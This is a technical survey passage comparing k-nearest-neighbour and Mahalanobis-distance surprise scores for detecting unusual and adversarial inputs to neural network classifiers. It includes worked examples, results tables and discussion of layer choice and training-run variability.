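### Nearest neighbours without the ratio

Research on out-of-distribution detection arrived at a simpler score. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measured the distance from a new input's trace to its k-th nearest training trace, whatever the class. This is k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) detection. It works as follows:

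1. Take the traces from the layer before the output and scale each to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
2. Find the distance from the new trace to its k-th nearest training trace.
3. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold, typically one that lets 95% of ordinary inputs pass.

They described their work as the first study of nearest-neighbour distance for this task, but Weiss and colleagues had tested DSA as an out-of-distribution detector a year earlier.

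The k-NN distance is closely related to LSA because it amounts to a density estimate. If the smallest ball around the new trace that contains k of the n training traces has volume V, the estimated density is k/(nV), so a larger distance always means a lower estimated density. Unlike a fixed bandwidth in LSA, the ball's radius is smaller where traces are crowded and larger where they are sparse.

A large k also protects against stray training points, since a single bad trace hardly affects the distance to the fiftieth neighbour. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet. Detection on ImageNet was almost as good when they used only 1% of the training data and reduced k to 10.

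In the reported tests, the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, k-NN wrongly accepted 29.15% of unusual images and Mahalanobis distance 37.94%, averaged over five sets of unusual images. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five sets but much worse on the other two. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where k-NN wrongly accepted 54.68% and Mahalanobis distance 87.43%.

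In an ImageNet experiment, leaving the traces unscaled raised the share of unusual images that passed by 61 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explained that ordinary images tend to produce longer traces than unusual ones, so two ordinary images can be far apart just because their activations are large. DSA also uses unscaled traces, so it may have the same weakness. Its good results on adversarial and corrupted images show that the weakness is not always serious, but those results come from other networks and other kinds of unusual input.

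In later comparisons, neither k-NN nor any other detector has a clear lead. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet and found that none was always the best across datasets. By 2026 k-NN was a common choice even outside image classification. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) applies it to a language model that looks for security flaws in code, because different kinds of flaw form separate groups of traces.

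Like DSA, k-NN detection must store the training traces. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists this as a limitation of such methods. The full set takes about 10 gigabytes for the ImageNet network that Sun and colleagues used, which has 2,048 numbers per trace.

A more basic limit is that distances reveal only changes that affect the network's activations. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that k-NN was unreliable at detecting corrupted images when it used traces from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. Corruption changes DINOv2's activations so little that a corrupted image is almost indistinguishable from its training neighbours. This is not necessarily a failure for a tester, since a network whose activations barely change may also classify the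 image correctly.

Dropping the ratio makes k-NN a clearer measure of novelty, but it also discards all information about competing classes. An input exactly between two crowded classes can have many close neighbours and look ordinary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, brought the classes back by estimating a separate k-NN density for each one. Their method, DuFP, computes two scores:

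- The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class.
- The atypicality score is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class at the new input.

DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to between 0 and 1 over the test set, and adds them with adjustable weights. In the plane example, the input between the classes would get the higher ambiguity score and the one on the far side the higher atypicality score. A tester can see from the separate scores whether ambiguity or atypicality makes an input suspicious, which a single DSA value does not show.

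Li and colleagues used DuFP to order test inputs so that the ones a network gets wrong come early. They compared it with other methods on six image and text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions. DuFP came first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. DSA did no better than random ordering, scoring between 49.3 and 50.5 in every case they tested, on a scale where random ordering gives about 50 and higher is better.

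That result provides little evidence about DSA as a score, because Li and colleagues divided the range of DSA into intervals and picked inputs that fell into new ones, instead of sorting the inputs by DSA. Each input falls into only one interval, so once the chosen inputs cover every interval the test set reaches, the order of the remaining inputs is arbitrary.

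## Scoring an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the training data

Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy (MDSA) summarizes the training traces by their mean and covariance matrix, then scores a new input by how far its trace is from that mean. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training traces vary little. Kim, Ju and colleagues introduced MDSA in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) for a study of driving images at Hyundai. They had wanted to use LSA, but LSA compares each input with every stored trace, which is slow when the training set is large.

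### The formula and a small example

A tester computes the mean training trace μ and the covariance matrix S once, and inverts S. The score of a new input x with trace α(x) is then

MDSA(x) = √[ (α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ) ]

If the neurons are uncorrelated, computing the Mahalanobis distance means dividing each neuron's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root.

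If two uncorrelated neurons each have a mean of 0 and their variances are 4 and 1, the traces (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 2, because the first neuron has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1.

The distance also depends on the correlation between neurons. If both neurons have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, they usually rise and fall together. The trace (1, 1) fits that pattern and scores 1.05, while (1, −1) does not and scores 3.16, even though both traces are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

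MDSA ranks inputs in the same order as the negative log density of a single Gaussian. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, the negative log density is half the square of MDSA plus a constant, so one rises whenever the other does. In the first example the two values are 3.03 and 4.53. Weiss and Tonella therefore regard MDSA, despite its name, as an alternative to LSA. MDSA replaces the thousands of small bumps in LSA's kernel density estimate with one large one.

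This makes the score less sensitive than DSA to a single stray training point. One corrupted image among 5,000 moves the mean by 1/5,000 of the image's distance from the others. An extreme outlier can still distort the covariance, because its deviation from the mean is squared. At a distance of 100, it adds about 2 to the variance in its direction, which triples a variance of 1.

### A probable misprint

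The formula in the 2020 paper uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. The 2023 journal article by Kim and colleagues defines C as the covariance matrix but uses C in the formula without inverting it. That would reverse the order of the scores in the first example. The trace (2, 0) would score √(4 × 4) = 4 and (0, 2) would score 2, so deviations would count most where the training data varies most.

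The missing inverse in the 2023 formula is almost certainly a misprint. The same article's estimate of how much computation MDSA takes includes a matrix inversion, which the printed formula would not need. Code based on the 2023 text should use the inverse of the covariance matrix.

### One distance per class, or per cluster

As with LSA, both papers compute a separate mean and covariance for each class of a classifier, but only one of each for a steering network.

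When each class has its own covariance, MDSA and the Gaussian density rank inputs the same way only within a class, because the density's normalizing constant depends on the covariance. Suppose a single neuron has a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 10 in class B. An input two standard deviations from its class mean scores 2 in either class, but its density is ten times lower in class B. MDSA measures how unusual an input is relative to the spread of its class, which is probably what a tester wants when some classes are naturally more varied than others.

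A single mean is a poor summary of a class whose traces form several separate groups. An input in the gap between two groups can look ordinary, as it can with the wide bumps in LSA. If half of a neuron's activations are near −10 and half are near 10, the mean is 0, and an input at 0 gets the lowest possible score. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, lists the need for roughly elliptical data among the method's main limits.

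Two multimodal versions deal with this, and Weiss and Tonella implemented both:

- Multimodal LSA (MLSA) fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, each with its own mean and covariance. The score is the negative logarithm of the mixture's density.
- Multimodal MDSA (MMDSA) first sorts the training traces into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. This assigns each trace to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its traces, and repeats until the clusters settle. Each cluster then gets its own mean and covariance, and a new input is compared with those of its cluster.

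If the two groups in the example each have a standard deviation of 1, MMDSA gives the input at 0 a score of 10 and an input at 10 a score of 0. A tester can also run either version within each predicted class.

But clustering leaves fewer traces for estimating each covariance matrix. For a layer of 128 neurons, each matrix has 8,256 distinct entries. If a class of 5,000 images is split into five clusters, there are only about 1,000 traces per matrix.

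Weiss and Tonella compared the versions by how early each placed a network's mistakes when it ordered test inputs. They used four datasets, each with and without corrupted inputs. Within predicted classes, the Gaussian mixture did better than ordinary LSA on seven of the eight test sets, whereas k-means made MDSA worse on all eight. So the extra flexibility helps one score and hurts the other, at least with their settings. (Multimodal scores have also worked for tagging names in text.)

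### Set-up and cost per input

With N training traces of d neurons, computing the covariance takes about N × d² multiplications. Inverting it takes about d³ by ordinary methods, or d^2.373 by the fastest known algorithm. With the fastest algorithm, the inversion takes more multiplications than the covariance only if d^0.373 > N, which for 50,000 training images would require a layer of about 4 trillion neurons. Kim and colleagues therefore can't be right in their 2023 conclusion that the inversion usually dominates because "typically d^0.373 > N". In their MNIST network, with 128 neurons in the layer, the covariances take about 800 million multiplications and the ten inversions about 20 million.

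After that, scoring a new input takes only about d² multiplications for d neurons, or 16,000 when d is 128, regardless of the size of the training set. LSA has to compare the input with about 5,000 traces of its predicted class, which involves 640,000 numbers, and DSA has to compare it with all 50,000 traces, which involves 6.4 million.

The tester doesn't have to keep the training traces. Weiss and Tonella point out that a program can compute the covariance from a stream of data without storing the full set. A developer could also give outside testers the means and inverse covariance matrices without sharing the training data.

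These are the times that Kim and colleagues reported in 2023, in seconds, with the effect of using a random 10% of the training data for MDSA:

| Dataset | LSA | DSA | MDSA | MDSA, 10% sample | Rank correlation of sample with full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84 | 494 | 8 | 6 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 325 | 1,805 | 16 | 10 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89 | 432 | 26 | 10 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27 | 333 | 20 | 11 | 0.64 |
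| ImageNet | 16,276 | – | 15,304 | 1,617 | 0.75 |

On ImageNet, MDSA took over four hours and was only 6% faster than LSA. Running the training images through the network took most of that time, and every version of surprise adequacy requires this step. Using a sample of 10% of these images cut the whole computation to 27 minutes.

The correlations are lowest for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where a 10% sample leaves so few images per class that LSA failed. MDSA still returned scores, which is arguably worse because the tester gets no warning. With 30% of the data, the correlation was 0.96 on both datasets.

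The scores depend on how a program handles a singular covariance matrix. The scikit-learn library, which Weiss and Tonella use for MDSA, computes a pseudo-inverse. This ignores any direction in which the training traces never varied, so a deviation in that direction adds nothing to an input's score. For LSA, they instead add a small amount to the matrix's diagonal, which makes the same deviation look very large.

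### How far the three scores agree

Kim and colleagues also measured how similarly the scores rank the same test inputs:

| Network | LSA and MDSA | LSA and DSA | DSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Dave-2 (steering) | 0.73 | – | – |
| Chauffeur (steering) | 0.88 | – | – |

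LSA and MDSA can be expected to agree. With this many neurons, Scott's rule makes each bump in LSA almost as wide as the class, and an average of thousands of such bumps looks much like one wide Gaussian.

On CIFAR-10, DSA ranks inputs almost independently of LSA, and the two are good at detecting different attacks. LSA separated BIM-B images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 99.6% and MDSA with 99.3%, but DSA's AUC was only 65.6%. For C&W images, DSA reached 79.9% while the other two were close to chance. The three scores therefore don't all measure the same quantity. An input can be close to the bulk of its class but far from any single training trace, or the reverse.

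Kim and colleagues recommended MDSA for general use because the scores mostly agree and MDSA takes the least computation. MDSA is a reasonable replacement for LSA, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that it can't replace DSA. LSA and MDSA are not always interchangeable either. On MNIST, where they agree least, MDSA detected C&W images with an AUC of about 86%, while LSA did not exceed 69% at any variance threshold.

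### Class means with one shared covariance

Researchers in out-of-distribution detection used the same distance before MDSA existed and have since studied its faults in much more detail. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix averaged over all the classes. Their score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, regardless of which class the network predicts.

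Sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes it much easier to estimate, but it requires assuming that every class varies in the same way. A 10% sample of CIFAR-100 has too few images per class to estimate separate matrices, but its 5,000 images together are enough for one matrix covering 64 neurons.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason for the assumption. If every class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the log density of a trace z in class c is, apart from a constant,

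−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. The rest is a weighted sum of the activations plus a fixed number, which is what the last layer of a classifier feeds into softmax. Lee and colleagues inferred that the traces of a trained classifier might follow such Gaussians.

The inference only works in one direction, since a softmax layer can classify well on traces that are far from Gaussian. One check was to assign each test image to the class with the nearest mean, which was as accurate as the network's own predictions. But this doesn't test the term that cancelled, which grows fastest as a trace moves away from all the classes. A network can therefore support the theory as a classifier and still be a bad fit for detecting unusual inputs.

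They also added two steps to the basic distance. The first changes every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the trace closer to the nearest class mean, then scores the changed image. In their experiments, this separated ordinary and unusual images better. The second computes the score at every layer and adds the results, using weights from a logistic regression trained on validation examples.

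The additions account for much of the method's success. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the plain distance detected 54.5% of SVHN house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the largest softmax value. Changing the pixels alone raised the plain distance's detection rate to 92.3%, combining layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. Testers use MDSA without either step. Later work on detection also mostly stopped combining layers and used only the last layer before the output.

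### Subtracting a background distance

SVHN is an easy test because house numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) looked at harder cases, such as a network trained on CIFAR-100 that receives CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets have different classes but similar photographs, and the plain Mahalanobis distance separated them with an AUC of only 74.9%.

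To find out why, they rotated the axes so that the new directions were uncorrelated. The squared distance is then the sum, over all directions, of the squared deviation divided by the variance. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, the unusual images were clearly farther from the class means. In all the others, the two groups deviated about equally, but those terms made up a large part of the total and obscured the difference.

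Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training traces regardless of class. It subtracts the squared distance under this background Gaussian from the squared distance to each class, and takes the smallest result as the score. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their terms nearly cancel.

A two-neuron example shows the advantages and disadvantages of this approach. Two equally large classes have means at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and each neuron has a variance of 1 within each class. Over all the data, the first neuron has a variance of 26, while the second still has a variance of 1.

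| Trace | Squared distance to nearest class | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), a class mean | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| (0, 0), between the classes | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (5, 4), unusual in the second neuron | 16 | 16.96 | −0.96 |

The third input is four standard deviations from its class mean in the second neuron, yet its relative distance is the same as that of the most typical input possible. Ignoring this deviation is an improvement if the second neuron carries only noise, but it discards evidence if the neuron responds to something new in the image.

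On networks trained from scratch, the change raised the AUC in all three of Ren and colleagues' tests:

- from 74.9% to 81.0% for CIFAR-10 images given to a CIFAR-100 network;
- from 88.5% to 89.7% for the reverse;
- from 53.1% to 69.0% for DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria.

However, the largest softmax value scored 80.1%, 89.3% and 66.5%, so the relative distance was only slightly better than the model's own uncertainty. It also did not help every network. The researchers tested a vision transformer, a type of image model, that they had pre-trained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned. On the first test, the plain distance scored 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They suggested that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions.

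In the DNA experiment, the plain distance's AUC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% by the end, even though the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. A tester who replaces a network with a more accurate version could therefore get a less useful surprise score.

The low-variance directions are not always noise. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) recomputed the scores with only some of the directions. For one pre-trained vision transformer, the best detection came mainly from the directions with the least variance. However, the paper also found that the relative distance was better than the plain one for most networks, with the largest gains for networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

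### Removing the length of the trace

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) asked why two ImageNet networks of similar accuracy can give very different results with the same distance. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from outside the ImageNet classes, one vision transformer wrongly accepted 31.3% of the images, while a slightly more accurate network, SwinV2-B, accepted 58.2%.

They attributed the difference to the lengths of the traces, measured as straight-line distance from zero. If the traces of one class follow a Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, they should all have nearly the same length, because so many separate deviations average out. This is roughly true of the first network. In SwinV2-B, lengths vary widely within and between classes, so the Gaussian model is wrong and a shared covariance fits few of the classes well.

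As a result, long traces get high scores and short traces get low ones, whether or not the image is unusual. For example, images of a single colour activate the network very little, so their traces are short and they get low scores, as if they were ordinary.

The repair is to divide every trace, in training and in testing, by its own length before computing anything else. k-NN detection does the same. Müller and Hein tried it on 44 ImageNet networks with five sets of unusual images. These are the percentages of unusual images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones:

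| Score | Average over 44 networks and five sets | SwinV2-B on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 58.2 |
| Relative | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Normalised (Mahalanobis++) | 34.9 | 31.3 |
| Relative and normalised | 38.9 | 34.4 |
| k-NN | 48.9 | 57.2 |
| Largest softmax value | 52.7 | 48.2 |

Normalising improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions belong to the family whose trace lengths were already well behaved, which supports the explanation. With the plain distance, SwinV2-B failed on ten of 17 kinds of simple synthetic images and a network based on CLIP failed on 14. After normalising, neither failed on any of them.

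Adding the relative distance as well made the average worse. The two corrections seem to remove some of the same noise, so the subtraction then removes useful information along with the remaining noise.

Plain Mahalanobis distance did far worse than k-NN in the ImageNet test by Sun and colleagues, but on average it does somewhat better over these 44 networks. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. For a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together, the plain distance wrongly accepted 95.5% of unusual images and the normalised distance 44.5%.

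### Later benchmarks and further repairs

The normalised distance is still among the best detectors in late 2026, but it misses most of the images in the hardest benchmark. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version came first on six of the eight, but even the best combination of detector and classifier wrongly accepted 64.4% of the images.

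These images are difficult because they resemble the training classes so closely that the original labellers confused them. This kind of unusual input is probably more important to a tester than a photograph of static, which is easy to catch and rarely turns up in use.

Janiak and colleagues varied the amount of normalisation by dividing each trace by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 gives the plain distance and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β depended on the network and the dataset. They chose β from the training data alone, based on how tightly the classes cluster and how many directions the traces vary in locally. This usually gave better results than fixing β at 0 or 1. No version of the distance was reliable across all the networks they tried.

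Other researchers have changed the covariance or the way the distances are combined:

- *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix itself. On unusual images close to the training data, this raised the average AUC of the plain distance from 68.8% to 79.8%, and it improved the relative distance as well.
- *COMBOOD* (2026) adds an adjustable constant to the distance. It can also replace the trace with just the largest and smallest activation in each layer, which keeps the covariance matrix small.
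- *MahaVar* (2026) looks at how much an input's distances to the different class means vary. An ordinary input should be close to one mean and far from the rest.

The plain Mahalanobis distance also performs unpredictably on data other than photographs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested it on recordings of brain activity with several kinds of distortion. Among the detectors based on the classifier, it performed best when the recordings had been resampled or their channels shuffled. It did worse than guessing when a filter had removed the slow waves. The filtered recordings may have produced shorter activation traces, as single-colour images do, but the study did not test that explanation.

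### What has reached software testing

Of these changes, test adequacy work seems to have adopted only the ones it developed itself, namely separate covariances for each predicted class and the multimodal versions. *TEASMA* (2023), a method for judging whether a test set is thorough enough, uses plain MDSA and the coverage measure based on it. *MetaSel* (2025), a method for selecting tests for fine-tuned networks, also uses the plain version as a baseline. Neither describes a background distance or normalised traces. *ADEPT*, the 2026 toolkit, doesn't include MDSA.

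Normalising would be the easiest fix to adopt, because it only requires dividing each trace by its length and has no settings. It would probably help less on the small networks common in testing research than on large ImageNet models. On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein found that normalising reduced the share of unusual images wrongly accepted from 79.5% to 72.9% for a ResNet-18, and from 76.6% to 74.5% for a ResNet-34. Both results also used a covariance shared across classes. With a separate covariance for each class, differences in length between classes do less harm, but differences within a class remain.

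## Detecting adversarial and corrupted inputs, and how layer and training run change the result

If a surprise score measures how unfamiliar an input is to a network, it should separate altered inputs from ordinary ones. In experiments, the AUC has ranged from 100% to below the 50% expected from guessing, depending on the attack, the score and the layer.

### The original detection experiment

Kim and colleagues ran the first test in 2018 on two image classifiers. The MNIST network classified 99.31% of its test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 82.27%. For each of the five attacks (FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and C&W), they took these steps:

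1. They altered the 10,000 test images to make 10,000 adversarial ones, and computed surprise scores for both groups.
2. They trained a logistic regression on the scores of 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 adversarial images, chosen at random.
3. They applied the regression to the remaining 9,000 images of each kind and computed the AUC.

With a single score as its input, the regression could learn from its examples only whether high surprise indicates an attack or the opposite.

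These are the AUC percentages for MNIST at the first layer and the last hidden layer:

| Score and layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, first layer | 100.00 | 99.94 | 100.00 | 98.17 | 99.48 |
| LSA, last hidden layer | 93.29 | 81.70 | 86.73 | 94.45 | 37.96 |
| DSA, first layer | 100.00 | 99.85 | 100.00 | 97.79 | 99.39 |
| DSA, last hidden layer | 98.45 | 99.43 | 97.40 | 97.07 | 99.10 |

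Perfect separation may be easy on MNIST because the digits have plain black backgrounds, where even a slight change to the pixels stands out in the early layers.

Adversarial inputs were harder to detect on CIFAR-10. DSA computed over all neurons had AUCs from 71.66% for BIM-B to 92.84% for C&W, and LSA did not exceed 62.73% for BIM-A at any layer. The paper's introduction gives 100% for MNIST, which is the best result over all attacks and layers, and 94.53% for CIFAR-10, which is the best that DSA achieved.

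### When attacks look more ordinary than real data

The lowest figure in the table is 37.96%, for LSA on C&W images at the last hidden layer. By that score, the C&W images looked more like the training data than real test images did more often than not.

If the regression had learned that low surprise indicates a C&W attack, the AUC would have been 62.04%. A few extreme scores may have skewed the regression. When Kim and colleagues plotted the sorted scores of the two groups, the curves crossed, which suggests that a minority of C&W images had unusually high surprise.

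DSA detected the same images at the same layer with an AUC of 99.10%. The activations therefore contained evidence of the attack that the density estimate missed.

An AUC below 0.5 can also result from a mistake in the test data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.326 for a detector of unusual documents. The "unusual" documents were memos, but the network's training data and the detector's reference data also included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. Removing the memos and retraining the network raised the AUC to 0.911. It also raised the AUC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.555 to 0.937 and that of k-NN from 0.634 to 0.924. This mistake can't explain the C&W result, because the attacked images were not in the training set, but it is worth ruling out when a detector does worse than guessing.

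### The choice of layer

Feinman and colleagues had used only the last hidden layer, on the assumption that it contains the most useful information for detection. Kim and colleagues tested the assumption by computing the scores at every layer. These are the AUC percentages for LSA at five of the eleven layers of the CIFAR-10 network, with the average over the attacks:

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W | Average |
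|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 72.91 | 61.59 | 63.30 | 76.85 | 74.01 | 69.7 |
| First pooling layer | 93.31 | 61.79 | 78.89 | 82.64 | 73.48 | 78.0 |
| Fourth activation layer | 83.31 | 62.73 | 86.15 | 80.86 | 80.42 | 78.7 |
| Third pooling layer | 63.46 | 51.86 | 99.77 | 67.62 | 56.21 | 67.8 |
| Last hidden layer | 59.28 | 52.66 | 99.60 | 73.26 | 62.15 | 69.4 |

(A pooling layer shrinks the image by keeping one value from each small patch.)

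For FGSM, the AUC ranges from 59.28% at the last hidden layer to 93.31% at the first pooling layer. The pattern is nearly the opposite for BIM-B, where detection is almost perfect at the deep layers. This may be because FGSM adds a fine pattern to the whole image, which affects the early layers directly, while BIM-B pushes the image far into the wrong class, which mostly affects the deep layers.

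A tester who knows the attack can try every layer on examples of it and keep the best one. Choosing a layer this way for each of the five attacks would give LSA an average AUC of 83.9% on CIFAR-10. If the attack is unknown, the tester has to use one layer for all five, and the best single layer averages 78.7%. Even that figure is optimistic, because identifying that layer would require examples of the attacks. The last hidden layer, which is the usual recommendation, averages 69.4%.

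DSA depended less on the choice of layer. Its best average, 83.3%, came from the last hidden layer, and Kim and colleagues concluded in 2018 that DSA benefits from deeper layers. DSA over all the neurons averaged 80.6%, better than nine of the eleven single layers, so it may be the safer choice against an unknown attack. Kim and colleagues also wrote that single layers gave much better results than all the neurons together, which is true if the tester picks the best layer for each attack after seeing the results.

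In the 2023 extension, Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with four classifiers and three scores. The deepest layer was best in 17 of 57 combinations of classifier, attack and score, and they no longer found good evidence for preferring deep layers, even with DSA. A layer picked at random would probably have been best even less often, since the CIFAR-100 network alone has 44 layers, so the deepest layer is not an unreasonable default. Of all 736 AUCs, 11 were 100% and 15 were below 50%.

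A tester who combines layers instead of choosing one has to decide how much weight to give each. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tested a Mahalanobis detector that learns these weights from examples. It was the best method at recognising photographs from another dataset when it learned from examples of the unusual images it would be tested on, but its performance fell sharply without them. Using several layers helped a convolutional network much more than a vision transformer, for which the gain was marginal.

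### A reproduction with 100 retrained networks

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues reproduced part of the 2018 experiment on MNIST, with a different network and their own code. Training is partly random, for example in the starting weights, so they trained the same design 100 times. For each network, they measured how well the scores separated ordinary test images from FGSM images, and from images with realistic corruptions such as a change of contrast or an added object.

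| Score and altered images | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, FGSM | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.046 (an error) | 0.988 |
| LSA, FGSM | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.882 | 0.963 |
| DSA, corrupted | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| LSA, corrupted | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.758 | 0.795 |

The two FGSM means are close to the 98.45% and 93.29% that Kim and colleagues found at the last hidden layer. On MNIST, both scores again detected altered digits far better than guessing, and DSA again detected them better than LSA. On corrupted images, the worst of the 100 DSA results was better than the best LSA result. Weiss and colleagues did not repeat the other four attacks, the CIFAR-10 experiments or the comparison of layers.

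Both scores did clearly worse on the corrupted images, which the 2018 experiment had not covered. Corrupted images are closer than adversarial ones to what a camera might produce, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

The minimum AUC of 0.046 can't be right, because a single result that low would raise the standard deviation to about 0.09. The same table gives the range as 0.023, which implies a minimum of 0.965. That also looks doubtful, because the range would be only 2.9 times the standard deviation, compared with 4.6 to 5.8 times in the other three rows. A minimum of 0.946, which differs from the printed value by one digit, would make the range about five times the standard deviation. The printed minimum and range may therefore both be wrong, though the mean looks sound.

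### How much the training run matters

According to the abstract, surprise adequacy "can be highly sensitive" to chance in training. The strongest evidence is LSA's range on FGSM images, from 0.882 to 0.963. In the worst run, LSA ranked an ordinary image above an attacked one in 11.8% of random pairs, about three times the 3.7% in the best run.

But those are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation was 0.014, so most runs were within a point or two of the average, and "highly sensitive" seems too strong. The body of the paper describes the instability only as possibly relevant in practice. The choice of layer had a much larger effect, at least on CIFAR-10, where it changed LSA's AUC for FGSM by 34 points.

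Some of the variation may also come from the attack, because each of the 100 networks was tested on its own set of FGSM images. The corruptions do not depend on the network, and the standard deviation on corrupted images was about half as large for both scores.

Two networks can have the same AUC and still rank individual images quite differently, so a stable AUC does not mean the rankings are stable. Weiss and colleagues did not compare the rankings, which matter more than the AUC to a tester who labels only the most surprising images.

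They checked whether a different bandwidth would make LSA more stable. With both Scott's rule, the default, and Silverman's rule, a similar formula, LSA detected FGSM images well and its results varied little between runs. The standard deviation of 0.014 is therefore close to the best LSA can do on this task, and a badly chosen bandwidth would make the results less stable.

Weiss and colleagues recommended computing LSA on several independently trained networks and taking the mean. This makes sense for a researcher comparing scores, but a tester usually has one network to release, and an input's surprise on other networks doesn't show how that one will respond.

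### Larger networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the 100-run experiment on a larger network. The 2023 extension by Kim and colleagues included a 44-layer network for CIFAR-100, trained once. At its last hidden layer, the three scores gave very similar results:

| Score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 68.68 | 52.95 | 61.93 | 89.69 |
| DSA | 63.93 | 52.68 | 60.14 | 85.61 |
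| MDSA | 68.49 | 53.04 | 62.40 | 88.16 |

Only the C&W results are good, and those for BIM-A are hardly better than guessing. Even BIM-B, which LSA detected almost perfectly in the deep layers of the CIFAR-10 network, was hard to detect here. The poor results may be partly due to the network, which classified only 50.54% of its test images correctly. Kim and colleagues used a much larger ImageNet network in other experiments but did not test attack detection on it.

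The closest large study of training effects is *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). It used eight sets of unusual images to test 21 detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and k-NN, on 56 ImageNet networks that had the same ResNet-50 design but were trained differently. No detector was best for every training method.

Detection improved as the network's accuracy rose to 76.19%, the level of the standard training method, and declined slightly at higher accuracies. Some methods that raise accuracy further, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the activations and make unusual images overlap more with ordinary ones. Detectors based on the network's outputs declined more than those based on distances in activation space, which were comparatively stable.

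Krumpl and colleagues did not vary the random starting weights or test LSA and DSA, so their study neither confirms nor refutes the instability that Weiss and colleagues found. But it suggests that teams should recheck their detectors whenever they change how they train the network.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All these experiments used attacks that aim only to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten published detectors and found that an attacker who also targets the detector could defeat all ten. One of them was the density-based detector by Feinman and colleagues, the forerunner of LSA. A high AUC on known attacks is therefore not evidence that a detector can withstand an attacker who targets it.

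Carlini and Wagner also warned against evaluating detectors on MNIST alone, because results there did not carry over to CIFAR-10. The surprise scores performed best on MNIST, which was the only dataset in the 2021 reproduction.

Deliberate attempts to evade the score usually don't matter to a tester who only wants to find weaknesses before release, but they do matter if the same score is later used to protect the deployed system.

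### Altered inputs and wrong answers

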